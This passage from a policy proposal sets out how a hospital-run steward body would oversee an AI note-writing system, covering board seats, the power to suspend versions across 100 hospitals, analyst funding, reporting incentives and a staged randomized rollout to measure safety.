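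Hospitals, clinicians and patients would hold most of the seats on the steward's board, and sellers the rest. The contracts would let the board suspend a version at all 100 hospitals, a power that the controllers' working group at Reagan National Airport never had. A seller might refuse such terms from one hospital but would find it harder to refuse them from 100.

The fee would raise $1 million a year, enough for five analysts at $200,000 each, including overheads. It must not rise with the number of reports, because that would discourage reporting. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned the workshop that rewarding people for being accident-free can have the same effect. The steward should also keep a year's costs in reserve and name a successor, to avoid the kind of gap that stopped most work on the National Vulnerability Database.

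Hospitals could join in stages, in random order, and begin the monthly audits before they join. Analysts could then compare errors in signed notes at hospitals that had joined with errors at hospitals still waiting, to find out whether the system made the notes safer.
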